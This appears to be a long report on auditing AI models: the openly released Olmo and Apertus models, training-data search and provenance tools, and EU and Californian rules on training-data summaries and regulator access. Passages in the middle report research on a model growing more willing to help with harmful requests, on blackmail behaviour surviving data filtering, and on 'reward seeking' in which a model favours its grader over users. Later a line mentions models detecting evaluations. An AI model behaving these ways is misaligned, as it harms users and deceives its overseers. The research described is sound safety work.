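In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, developers teach it to answer requests, using sample answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and automatic rewards for correct ones. Throughout training, they save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Developers of open-weight models typically publish the final checkpoint but little information about the training data.

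*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a release that covers every stage of the models' development. It contains models with 7 and 32 billion weights, the 5.9 trillion tokens of the pretraining mix, the larger pool from which Ai2 drew that mix, and all the post-training examples. Ai2 also published the training logs, the intermediate checkpoints, and the code for training, data processing and testing. Ai2 has worked this way since the first version, for which *OLMo* (2024) lists more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 training steps, and tools that show which data the model saw at each step.

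Apertus comes in versions with 8 and 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, list the weights, checkpoints, training code and tests among the released material. They also published programs that rebuild most of the training data from public datasets. An auditor can download OLMo's training text directly, but has to reconstruct most of Apertus's, which is possible only while those datasets stay online.

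Apertus 1.5 came out in July 2026. Its model card, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, said the technical report, training pipelines and intermediate checkpoints would follow "in the coming weeks", so at first outsiders had the new weights but could not retrace how the team had made them.

### How good the models are

Ettinger and colleagues compared their best model with Apertus and with Qwen 3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The scores are percentages.

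| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think (32B) | Apertus Instruct (70B) | Qwen 3 (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 0.1 | 70.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 9.7 | 90.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 27.9 | 67.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 70.2 | 88.8 |

Olmo was close to Qwen overall, although Ai2 had trained it on about a sixth as many tokens. Apertus did badly at mathematics partly because its first version was not trained to reason at length before answering.

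These scores are about a year old, and the leading open-weight models of late 2026 are far ahead of every model in the table. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus 1.5 has narrowed the gap, but that the 70-billion-parameter model remains well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Auditors can examine OLMo and Apertus more thoroughly than any leading model, but their findings may not hold for more capable systems.

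### Searching for test questions

A high benchmark score means little if the questions were in the model's training data. When that data is secret, an auditor can only look for indirect signs, such as the model completing a question word for word. With Olmo 3, the auditor can search the training data for each question. If 60 of 500 questions turn up, the auditor can compare the model's score on those 60 with its score on the other 440.

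Such overlaps have misled researchers. Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments in which rewarding an open-weight model for spurious reasons improved its test results as much as rewarding correct answers. One explanation is that the model's undisclosed training data already contained the test, so almost any further training brought out the answers. For its own reward experiments, Ai2 removed questions that overlapped with the earlier training data. A search for exact wording still misses translated or rephrased questions.

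### Matching a sentence about Celine Dion

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that finds passages of a model's answer that occur word for word in its training data. The tool uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow. Because the list is sorted, a program can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary, without scanning trillions of tokens.

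*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses an answer about the singer Celine Dion as an example. The program splits the answer into tokens. From the start of each word, it looks for the longest sequence that also occurs in the training data. Starting at "Her", it finds "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The next word in the answer is "Eurovision", but no training document contains those nine words followed by "Eurovision", so the match ends. Starting at "career", the program finds the same sequence without its first word, and discards it because the longer match already contains it. "Eurovision Song Contest with the song" belongs to a separate match. The user can then open the documents that contain each sequence.

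*Understanding AI from the Inside* claims too much when it presents OLMoTrace as a way to identify memorised content and attribute it to its source. The phrase about the song contest would fit almost any winner, so the model could have learned it from hundreds of articles. Many other documents probably report Dion's victory in different words, some of them in French. The model may have learned the fact from those, even though OLMoTrace displays a document that happens to share the wording. If Ai2 deleted that document and retrained the model, the model would probably write much the same sentence.

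The lack of a match also doesn't rule out a document as the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test in which researchers renamed the variables in computer code. Each new name interrupts the match, so a long passage breaks into short pieces that many programs share. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of 7 tokens. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked in the results.

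### Testing what caused a behaviour

To show that some data caused a behaviour, researchers have to change the data, or at least what the model retains of it, and see whether the behaviour changes. A Georgia Tech team tried this with social reasoning, the ability to interpret people's feelings and intentions. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (August 2026) reports that they sampled 5.68 million of the roughly 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's data, spread over 576 categories. They estimated how strongly each document had influenced the model's answers on a test, then added up the estimates by category. Literature, customer support and other dialogue-rich writing had an unusually large influence on social reasoning.

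The team then made Olmo "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, and its social-reasoning score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026) describes this as only "partial causal validation", fairly, because unlearning damages what a finished model learned from certain texts, and the result may differ from a model that never saw them. The researchers also found the estimates for individual documents too noisy to use on their own.

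Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, examined why post-training had made Olmo more willing to help with harmful requests, for example when the user presented them as fiction. The cause was training on pairs of better and worse answers, which had improved the model in general. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one discouraged the request. Goodfire then changed the training data and measured the effect against Ai2's own checkpoints. It also found a greater willingness to write fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills fish, which nobody had thought to test for.

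However, removing suspicious examples doesn't always work. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied Google's Gemini using Olmo's post-training data. Developers often train a model on answers written by another model, the "teacher". For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with those of another model removed behaviours such as blackmail in a contrived test, but deleting the prompts altogether did not. The remaining answers evidently carried enough of the teacher's habits to produce the behaviours. An auditor who deletes a set of examples and sees no change therefore cannot conclude that those examples did not contribute to the behaviour.

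Checkpoints let researchers find the training stage at which a behaviour appears. Apollo Research and OpenAI had developed a test for "reward seeking", in which a model comes to care about pleasing whatever grades it instead of doing the task. They used invented documents to teach a model what its grader liked and what others, such as users, liked, then tracked whose wishes it favoured as reinforcement learning (training by reward) progressed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) describes repeating the test on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, which did not reproduce the original finding. This is mildly reassuring about Olmo but doesn't refute that finding, which concerned other models.

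### Opt-outs and personal data in Apertus

The Swiss team made more promises about its data than most developers do. Website owners can refuse automated visitors through a file called robots.txt. Dataset builders who respect this file usually check it when they copy a page, so a later refusal has no effect on copies they already have. Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied refusals retroactively. They took the million English and the million non-English domains that contributed the most text, read each available robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025, and deleted the blocked material from all their web data going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens.

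This claim is unusually easy to check because an outsider can rebuild the data and compare it with archived robots.txt files. But the filter has gaps. If a site was offline or had no robots.txt file, the team treated its text as usable. The team also didn't check smaller sites outside the two lists, and an article whose publisher refused could remain in the data as a copy from another website. The model card for version 1.5 contains a more qualified promise to respect refusals "where possible".

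The claim about personal data is much weaker than it sounds. The team searched for text with recognisable patterns, namely email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers (IBANs), and replaced it with markers. The filter does not cover names, home addresses or medical details. The team also left mathematical texts and computer code unfiltered because the patterns produced too many false alarms there. Readers can tell from the description alone that the filter would leave a story about a named person's illness untouched, and they can use the rebuilt data to test whether it missed any email addresses.

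The Apertus team used a method called Goldfish loss to limit memorisation. Ordinary pretraining scores the model on every token. Goldfish loss skips some of them, about 2% in this case, so the model is not trained to predict those tokens and tends to diverge from the original when it reproduces a passage. To measure the effect, the researchers inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, into the training data between 1 and 128 times. They report that the model largely failed to reproduce passages word for word even after 128 repetitions. The passages are public, so an auditor can give the model the start of each one and compare its continuation with the original. This test does not rule out close paraphrase, or recall of famous texts that occur on the web far more than 128 times.

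Nobody can verify legal compliance in the same way. In June 2026, the Swiss AI Initiative advertised Apertus on its homepage as "Compliant at Scale" and built to meet the requirements of the EU AI Act. By November, it had changed the wording to "Responsible at Scale" and described techniques for respecting opt-outs and removing personal data. The later wording is better because outsiders can examine these techniques, but only a regulator or a court can decide whether they satisfy the law.

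The Apertus team handles deletion requests by updating its data filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year. But Apertus 1.5 was made by training Apertus 1.0 further, so it may retain what 1.0 learned from a page that the filter now excludes. People can also keep using old copies, as with the models trained on LAION-5B.

### What should "open source" require?

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires a developer to release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, but only enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe all the data, including any it cannot share, and say where others can get the parts that are public or for sale.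 The open-source label has some legal value because the EU AI Act exempts certain open-source models from some documentation duties.

OSI's best argument is that developers may lawfully train on data they cannot lawfully share. A hospital may have permission to train a model on patients' scans but could never publish the scans. EU copyright law lets developers copy web pages for text and data mining unless the owner objects, but it does not let them republish the pages. Ai2 accepts some legal risk by publishing web text, since it cannot license articles that belong to other people.

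Data can also become unavailable after a model's release. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained its Pythia models on a public dataset called the Pile, which included a large collection of pirated books. In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group got the host to take the books down. Under a definition that required all the data to be available, Pythia would then have stopped being open source, even though the models had not changed.

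The Software Freedom Conservancy and the Free Software Foundation, two nonprofits that defend users' rights over software, are among the critics who answer that people cannot fully study or modify a model without its data. The Foundation accepts that a developer may have good moral reasons to withhold medical records, but still would not call a model trained on them free. This is a strong reply to the hospital example, because a model can be useful and responsibly made without being open source. Critics also worry that a company could claim it cannot share its data when it just prefers to keep it secret.

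Defenders of OSI's approach fear that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to weak models. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which built on Apertus, told Ibrahim that a truly open-source model has to go without some data and performs worse as a result. Olmo 3.1's scores against Qwen 3 suggest that the loss in performance need not be large, at least for models of that size.

The critics are right about auditing, because a description of the data would not have let anyone search for test questions, trace the answer about Dion or find the pairs that made Olmo more compliant. OSI's rule is more defensible as a minimum for sensitive fields, where the alternative is often to publish nothing. The single label "open source" does not show this difference. An auditor can learn more from an item-by-item rating of AI models' openness, such as the OSAI Index, whose criteria include whether approved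 licences cover all the data sources.

### Repeating a training run

Published data and code do not prove that the published weights were produced with them. A developer could leave a dataset out of the release, and no search of the released data would reveal the omission. The most direct check is to train the model again and compare the results.

Few auditors could afford to repeat the training. Ettinger and colleagues put the training of Olmo 3 Think 32B at about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. This excludes the research that produced the recipe, which an auditor would not have to repeat. For the Apertus model with 70 billion weights, pretraining alone would cost around $14 million at Olmo's prices and efficiency. The computation needed for pretraining grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, and that product is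 about six times Olmo's.

A second training run would not produce identical weights, because the order of additions can vary when thousands of chips work in parallel, and the tiny rounding differences this causes build up over weeks. An auditor has to decide how large a difference is suspicious, and would need to repeat the training several times to know how much the weights normally vary between runs.

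Intermediate checkpoints allow a cheaper test. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data listed for the next stretch, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Olmo 3 32B processed about 8 billion tokens per 1,000 steps, the interval between checkpoints in the first OLMo release. At the speed Ettinger and colleagues report, repeating a stretch of that length would take about 1,130 chip-hours and cost about $2,300. An auditor could pick a few stretches at random, so the developer wouldn't know in advance which ones would be checked. The test requires the internal state of the training program as well as the weights, and the effect of a small amount of undisclosed data might still be indistinguishable from normal variation.

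Parts of post-training are also affordable. Each of Ai2's training runs on pairs of better and worse answers took about 18 hours on 64 chips, again roughly $2,300 at the same price. Goodfire could therefore experiment with that stage without repeating the weeks of pretraining.

Repeating a full training run is more realistic with smaller models. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents them as a way to study language models with modest computing resources. An auditor could train one with and without a suspect dataset and compare the results. But Ettinger and colleagues note that small models often do no better than chance at mathematics and programming, so this comparison could miss an effect that appears only in models that have learned those skills.

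## The EU AI Act and California: training-data summaries and regulators' inspection powers

Ai2 and the Swiss team chose to publish their training data. Most developers keep theirs secret, but the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, and California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, now require them to publish at least a summary. The AI Act also gives public authorities much more access, in some cases to the datasets, the source code and the model itself, though they must keep most of what they see confidential.

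### What the EU summary must contain

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, like the models behind chatbots, to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". This includes providers of open-source models. The summary must follow the AI Office's template, which is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

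The template begins with the provider, the model and the size of the training data. For text, the provider ticks one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Olmo 3's pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens would fall in the same range as a dataset of 2 billion tokens. The provider also describes the kinds of content and the languages, and gives the date it last collected data.

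The next part lists the sources, and the detail required depends on the type of source. For public datasets, the provider must name and link to each "large" one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind (text, images and so on) used in training. A provider that used 5 trillion tokens of text from public datasets would have to name only those above 150 billion tokens. It could cover a collection of 200,000 pirated books with a general description, because at 100,000 tokens per book the collection holds 20 billion tokens.

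A provider that collected web pages itself must name its crawlers (the programs that copy the pages), describe how they handle paywalls and robots.txt files, and give the months of collection. It must also list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. This list would probably cover most of the scraped text but could leave out small sites, such as a local newspaper's. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell copyright holders on request whether they used an unlisted site. Small companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

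The template requires much less detail about other sources. For data licensed from copyright holders, the provider states only that such licences exist and what type of content they cover, such as text or images. It must say whether it trained on users' conversations with its models or on data from its other services. If it trained on the output of another company's model, it must name that model.

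The last part of the summary covers how the provider respected copyright owners' refusals to let their work be used and what it did to remove illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. The provider does not have to disclose anywhere in the summary the proportions in which it mixed its sources.

The Commission had to follow Recital 107 of the Act, under which the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and protect trade secrets. The Commission justifies the thin rules on licensed data on the grounds that copyright holders already know about the contracts because they are parties to them. That is a good reason from a publisher's point of view, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether a model learned mostly from one country's newspapers.

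### California's twelve items

AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially changed since January 2022 and made available to Californians, even for free. The law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, requires "a high-level summary of the datasets" covering twelve items, including the datasets' sources or owners and whether they contain personal information. Systems used only for security, only for flying aircraft or only by federal defence bodies are exempt.

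The drafters had first required a "description of each dataset". The law firm ECJ thinks they changed this because they recognized that a developer's choice of datasets may itself be a secret. It also says that a single summary of all the datasets arguably defeats the law's purpose, because a plain list of sources would not tell readers which owner supplied which dataset.

Developers have mostly chosen the collective summary. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs. The table compares it with the two sets of requirements.

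| Subject | EU template | AB 2013 | OpenAI's Californian summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one | Sources or owners | "Publicly available data"; names none |
| Scraped websites | Crawlers, dates, top 10% of domains | No separate item | Nothing specific |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and what type | Whether bought or licensed | Data from partnerships with third parties |
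| Size | One of three ranges for each type | Number of data points, in ranges | "Trillions of tokens" for all types together |
| Copyright | How the provider respected refusals | Whether any data are protected | Some "may be protected" |
| AI-generated data | Names of the models that produced them | Whether used | Used |
| Dates | Latest collection; period of web scraping | Collection period and first use | Collection since about 2018; first use in 2021 |

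Readers can check one point even in a text this short. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so it must have used training data before 2021. OpenAI probably means only the data for systems the law covers, those from 2022 onwards, but it does not say so.

Anthropic's summary is longer than OpenAI's and goes through the items one by one. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed that it uses a general-purpose web crawler, while OpenAI did not specify how it collects public data. Neither company named a dataset.

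AB 2013 contains no penalties, and Crowell's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that it does not specify who enforces it. The state will probably use its general law against unfair competition to enforce it. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that California's justice department has asked for money from that law's fund to monitor the summaries.

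### Who has published a summary in the EU

The EU duty began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it for another year. During that year the largest developers mostly ignored the template. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Both companies put very brief descriptions of the training data in their model documentation, as they had before. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, these descriptions fell far short of the detail the template requires.

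Smaller teams did much better. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) grades the five summaries its authors had reviewed by March 2026. Apertus got top marks throughout, and only the summary for Microsoft's Phi failed. The paper argues that if small research teams can fill in the template, well-funded companies can too. The comparison is slightly unfair because the Apertus team had already documented its data for publication and had few secrets to protect, but it does show that the work is not too hard.

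Providers published summaries faster as enforcement approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before fines became possible. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the March review's three authors work, counted again in August. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries. Some summaries are lawfully missing, because providers have until August 2027 to publish them for models on the EU market before August 2025.

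Many of the summaries are vague or incomplete. In August AIAL reported that none of them mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for its Grok models did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. The public cannot tell whether either omission is a breach, because a disputed book collection may fall below the 3% threshold and xAI may filter its data without describing the filter.

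OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies its disclosures about the types and quantities of data to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". OpenAI has therefore described the data for future versions before releasing them. The template allows one summary for several versions only if its content would be identical for each. If a provider trains a model further on data that change the summary, it must publish an update within six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The size ranges are so broad that OpenAI's description may well stay accurate, but a reader in 2027 won't know whether anyone has checked it against the later versions.

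The AI Office can order corrections and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fines are publicly known, but AIAL cites a Euractiv report that the office is investigating whether providers comply with the duty to publish training-data summaries.

### xAI's lawsuit against California

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general over AB 2013 around the time the law took effect. The company argues that even a partial account of its training sources could show rivals what data to collect. It makes three constitutional claims. Under the First Amendment, the state may not force it to speak about how it builds Grok. The law is too vague for a company to know what it must disclose. And revealing trade secrets would amount to the state taking property without compensation.

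California answers that the summaries are factual information about a product, which a state can require more easily than other speech. It argues that they help people compare systems and see where biases may come from, and that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to publish.

The last argument succeeded at the first stage, when District Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he found the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The Spanish government's security argument over BOSCO failed for a similar reason.

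xAI appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech and might have been expected to oppose compelled disclosure, supported California. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products, and that AB 2013 does not appear to impose an undue burden on xAI's speech.

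At the appeal court's hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. That question raises xAI's best point, because the statute introduces its list of twelve items with "including, but not limited to". The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and the duty remains in force. A win for xAI would only suspend the law temporarily, because the court is not yet deciding whether it is constitutional.

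A victory for California could also have a drawback for auditors. The state's lawyers argue that the law's burden is light because it requires only high-level descriptions. If the court accepts this, the state will find it harder to call a summary like OpenAI's too short.

### What an outsider can test with a summary

The most useful entry in an EU summary is the name of a public dataset, because outsiders can then examine it. Hong and colleagues could not say which commercial models were trained on CommonPool. If a provider lists CommonPool as a large dataset, their findings apply to that provider's model, at least for the parts of CommonPool the provider used.

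Website owners can check providers' claims about their crawlers. For example, a provider might name its crawler and state that it obeys robots.txt. If a newspaper blocked that crawler in March 2025 and its server logs show the crawler copying articles in June, the newspaper has evidence against the claim, unless another program was using the crawler's name. The list of domains is weaker evidence, because an owner who finds their site on it cannot tell which pages the provider took, or whether it took them before or after the block.

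Neither kind of summary lets an auditor search the training data for test questions, look up a person's name in it, or retrain the model without some of the examples. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), several AI researchers and organisations told the court in xAI's appeal that undisclosed training data can conceal personal information, illegal material and benchmark contamination (test questions in the training data). They are right about the danger, but a summary under AB 2013 would reveal almost none of the contamination.

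Outsiders also have to trust that a summary is complete. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but the European Commission rules out "a work-by-work assessment" of whether particular content was used to train a model. A provider that left out a dataset would probably be caught only through a whistleblower, a lawsuit or an inspection.

### Inspecting high-risk systems

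Authorities can demand much more than a summary when a system is "high-risk". The Act uses this term for AI in certain regulated products and for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and decisions on essential public benefits. Each EU country appoints market surveillance authorities to supervise these systems. The financial supervisor normally fills this role for banks, while police and border systems fall under the data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence.

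The European Commission's *Article 74* gives the article's text as amended in July 2026. Under paragraph 12, providers must give the authorities full access to the documentation and the "training, validation and testing data sets". Developers use validation data to adjust a model during development and test data to measure its performance. Access must be "limited to what is necessary to fulfil their tasks", and the authorities can examine the data remotely through an interface.

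Access to source code has stricter conditions. Under paragraph 13, the authority must make "a reasoned request", and access must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation must also have been "exhausted or proved insufficient".

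In the rent-allowance example, an authority inspecting the learned version would start with the past applications and the documentation. It could spot the skewed figures for the harbour district and ask which files the investigators had opened. It could then test the system on matched applications. It would have grounds to ask for the code only if it still could not explain the results.

This order makes sense for learned systems, because the training code contains little of the decision rule. But Article 74 does not mention the weights, which contain most of it. The authorities also have powers under the EU's general rules on product inspection, including taking samples and reverse-engineering them, and the Act lets them use these powers remotely. An authority could probably use them to obtain a trained model, though a provider might dispute this.

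An authority that had to exhaust every other check before reading a rule-based program's code could waste months. The Act mostly avoids this problem because its definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only execute rules written by people. BOSCO would probably fall outside that definition, so a Spanish applicant would still depend on the transparency law.

For now, authorities have little reason to use these powers, because they can hardly show that they need source code to check requirements that do not yet apply. The requirements for sensitive uses such as hiring and benefits were due to apply from August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

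### Evaluating general-purpose models

The powers over general-purpose models are already in force. The AI Office may evaluate such a model itself from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office may check whether a provider complies with the Act when the information the provider has supplied is insufficient. It may also investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

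The Office would normally begin with written questions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to demand information as the foundation of enforcement, because the Office cannot judge compliance without knowing how a model was trained and what it can do. The Office may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal testing and safeguards. To evaluate the model, the Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" (an API lets programs query the model). The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. Unlike Article 74, Article 92 lets the Commission ask for code without first exhausting other tests.

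Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, the Commission can request a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while it runs. Access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", which is more than Transluce gets at OpenAI.

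The Commission can also require the provider to stop logging what the evaluators do. This makes it harder for the provider to learn the tests and adjust its model to pass them. It does not stop the model from detecting that it is being tested, but evaluators with access to the weights could look for signs of that inside the model.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous twelve months. This rule is sensible, but the people with the most experience of testing leading models include those at METR and Apollo Research, whom the companies have given access to their models. The regulation does not exclude them automatically, so the Commission will have to decide how much such ties matter. The provider can object to an expert but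 must give reasons.

Experts must commit to confidentiality and maintain suitable security measures, and the Commission can dismiss them if they don't. Article 78 of the Act also binds the authorities to confidentiality, including when they inspect high-risk systems. If the Commission moves towards a fine, the provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can see the documents in the case file under strict terms. The public has no comparable right, so an official finding could be impossible for anyone else to repeat even if it is well supported.

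No evaluation under Article 92 had become public by early December 2026, so nobody knows how much of this access the Commission will request.

### Why researchers have no right of access

The AI Act gives independent researchers no general right to see the data, code or weights of any system. They can take part only if an authority appoints them, or indirectly if the scientific panel takes up their concerns. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, lets vetted researchers apply for data held by very large online platforms.

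Critics of this choice can point to faults in AI systems that outsiders found without any authority asking them to look. Journalists discovered how Rotterdam's model scored migrant mothers, and academics found the private documents in CommonPool. An authority has limited staff and its own priorities, so it may miss a problem that a specialist in, say, disability benefits would notice. Blankvoort and colleagues add that researchers are struggling to understand the data behind large language models because developers disclose less than they used to.

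The defence of restricting access is that access creates risks. A stolen copy of the weights cannot be recalled, and training data may contain medical records or licensed books that the developer has no right to pass on. A regulator can impose secrecy on a few appointed experts far more easily than on every university that applies. This argument is convincing for the weights of the most capable models, but much weaker for questions that a developer could answer by running a researcher's analysis on its own machines, as Amsterdam did for journalists. The Act could have required developers to run such analyses, with no need for researchers to copy any files.

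### Trade agreements and source code

A government that wants to inspect source code may also have to consider its trade agreements. Since the 2010s, many of these have barred governments from demanding the source code of foreign companies' software. The clauses address companies' well-founded fear that governments, especially China's, would make them hand over code in return for market access and then pass it to local competitors.

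The clauses differ in what they allow. The Pacific trade agreement CPTPP, in force since 2018, bars governments from demanding source code as a condition of import or sale, but only for mass-market software outside critical infrastructure. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, has neither limit and also protects any "algorithm expressed in that source code". But it lets regulators obtain code "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks.

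The EU's agreement with the United Kingdom has narrower exceptions. They cover courts, competition authorities and regulators that protect the public safety of users online. If a Dutch authority wanted a British company's code to check its hiring software for discrimination, it would probably have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions and show that its demand was necessary. The EU's later agreement with New Zealand, in force since 2024, avoids this problem by allowing regulators to examine code before or after sale to check compliance with the law, including rules against discrimination and bias.

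Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, warned in a 2021 study for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations that a source-code clause would restrict the EU's freedom to regulate AI. Critics like her worry most about the clause's effect on future rules. A law requiring every vendor to submit its code for an outside audit before sale would not count as a "specific investigation", nor would a right for researchers to read the code. Even if a government could defend such a law under an exception, the risk of a dispute might discourage it from passing it.

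Defenders answer that the exceptions already allow what regulators need, and the AI Act partly supports this view. Articles 74 and 92 both require a reasoned request about a particular system or model, which is close to the wording of the North American exception, although the EU is not bound by it. No trade tribunal is known to have ruled against an AI regulator's demand for code. But the critics have the better argument about the older and narrower clauses, because governments that signed them before having any AI rules could not know what their regulators would later need.

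In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for source-code rules in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it wanted room to debate its own regulation of technology companies. US business groups objected. The text negotiators published in July 2024 contains no source-code rule.

The clauses cover source code and sometimes algorithms, but not training data, and it is unsettled whether they cover weights, which no programmer writes. They also do not protect software that a government owns, such as BOSCO. The North American digital trade rules exclude government purchasing, so a public body that buys software can still require access to the code in the contract.

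## The EU Digital Services Act: data for vetted researchers

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, before the AI Act, gives independent researchers a right to data about some of the most widely used machine-learning systems, the recommenders that choose what people see online. The AI Act gives them no right of access. The DSA regulates online platforms and search engines, and puts extra duties on "very large" ones, which reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month. Article 40 requires these companies to share data with researchers who study the risks their services pose to society.

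Before the DSA, researchers depended on data that the companies chose to offer and could withdraw. Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024.

### Three channels

Article 40 and the Act's enforcement chapter create three separate ways to obtain information from a platform.

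| Channel | Who can use it | Who decides | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data, Article 40(12) | Researchers, including those at nonprofits | The company, supervised by the European Commission | Posts, reaction counts and other things visible on the service |
| Non-public data, Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers | A national regulator | Data held by the company that a specific study needs |
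| Regulators' powers, Articles 40(1), 40(3) and 67 to 72 | The Commission and, for some of them, national regulators | The regulator itself | Internal data, explanations of algorithms, databases, inspections |

The first channel mostly helps researchers collect public data in bulk. Anyone can read a public post, but a researcher who wants to compare a million posts needs the company to provide an interface or at least not block automated collection.

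Each EU country has appointed a Digital Services Coordinator, an independent authority that assesses researchers' applications for data. The coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the final decision. For most large platforms, that is Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator.

Researchers can use the third channel only if a regulator appoints them as experts. Under Article 40(3), a company must explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender if the regulator asks. The Act also lets Commission inspectors enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff about how its algorithms work. In January 2025, the Commission asked X for internal documents about its recommender and for access to some of its commercial data interfaces.

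### Do any of them reach code, weights or training data?

Public data includes none of these. It is uncertain whether the data available to vetted researchers includes them, because neither the Act nor the delegated act that implements it defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms exploit this gap by treating the word as if it meant only aggregated, anonymised figures in datasets they have already prepared.

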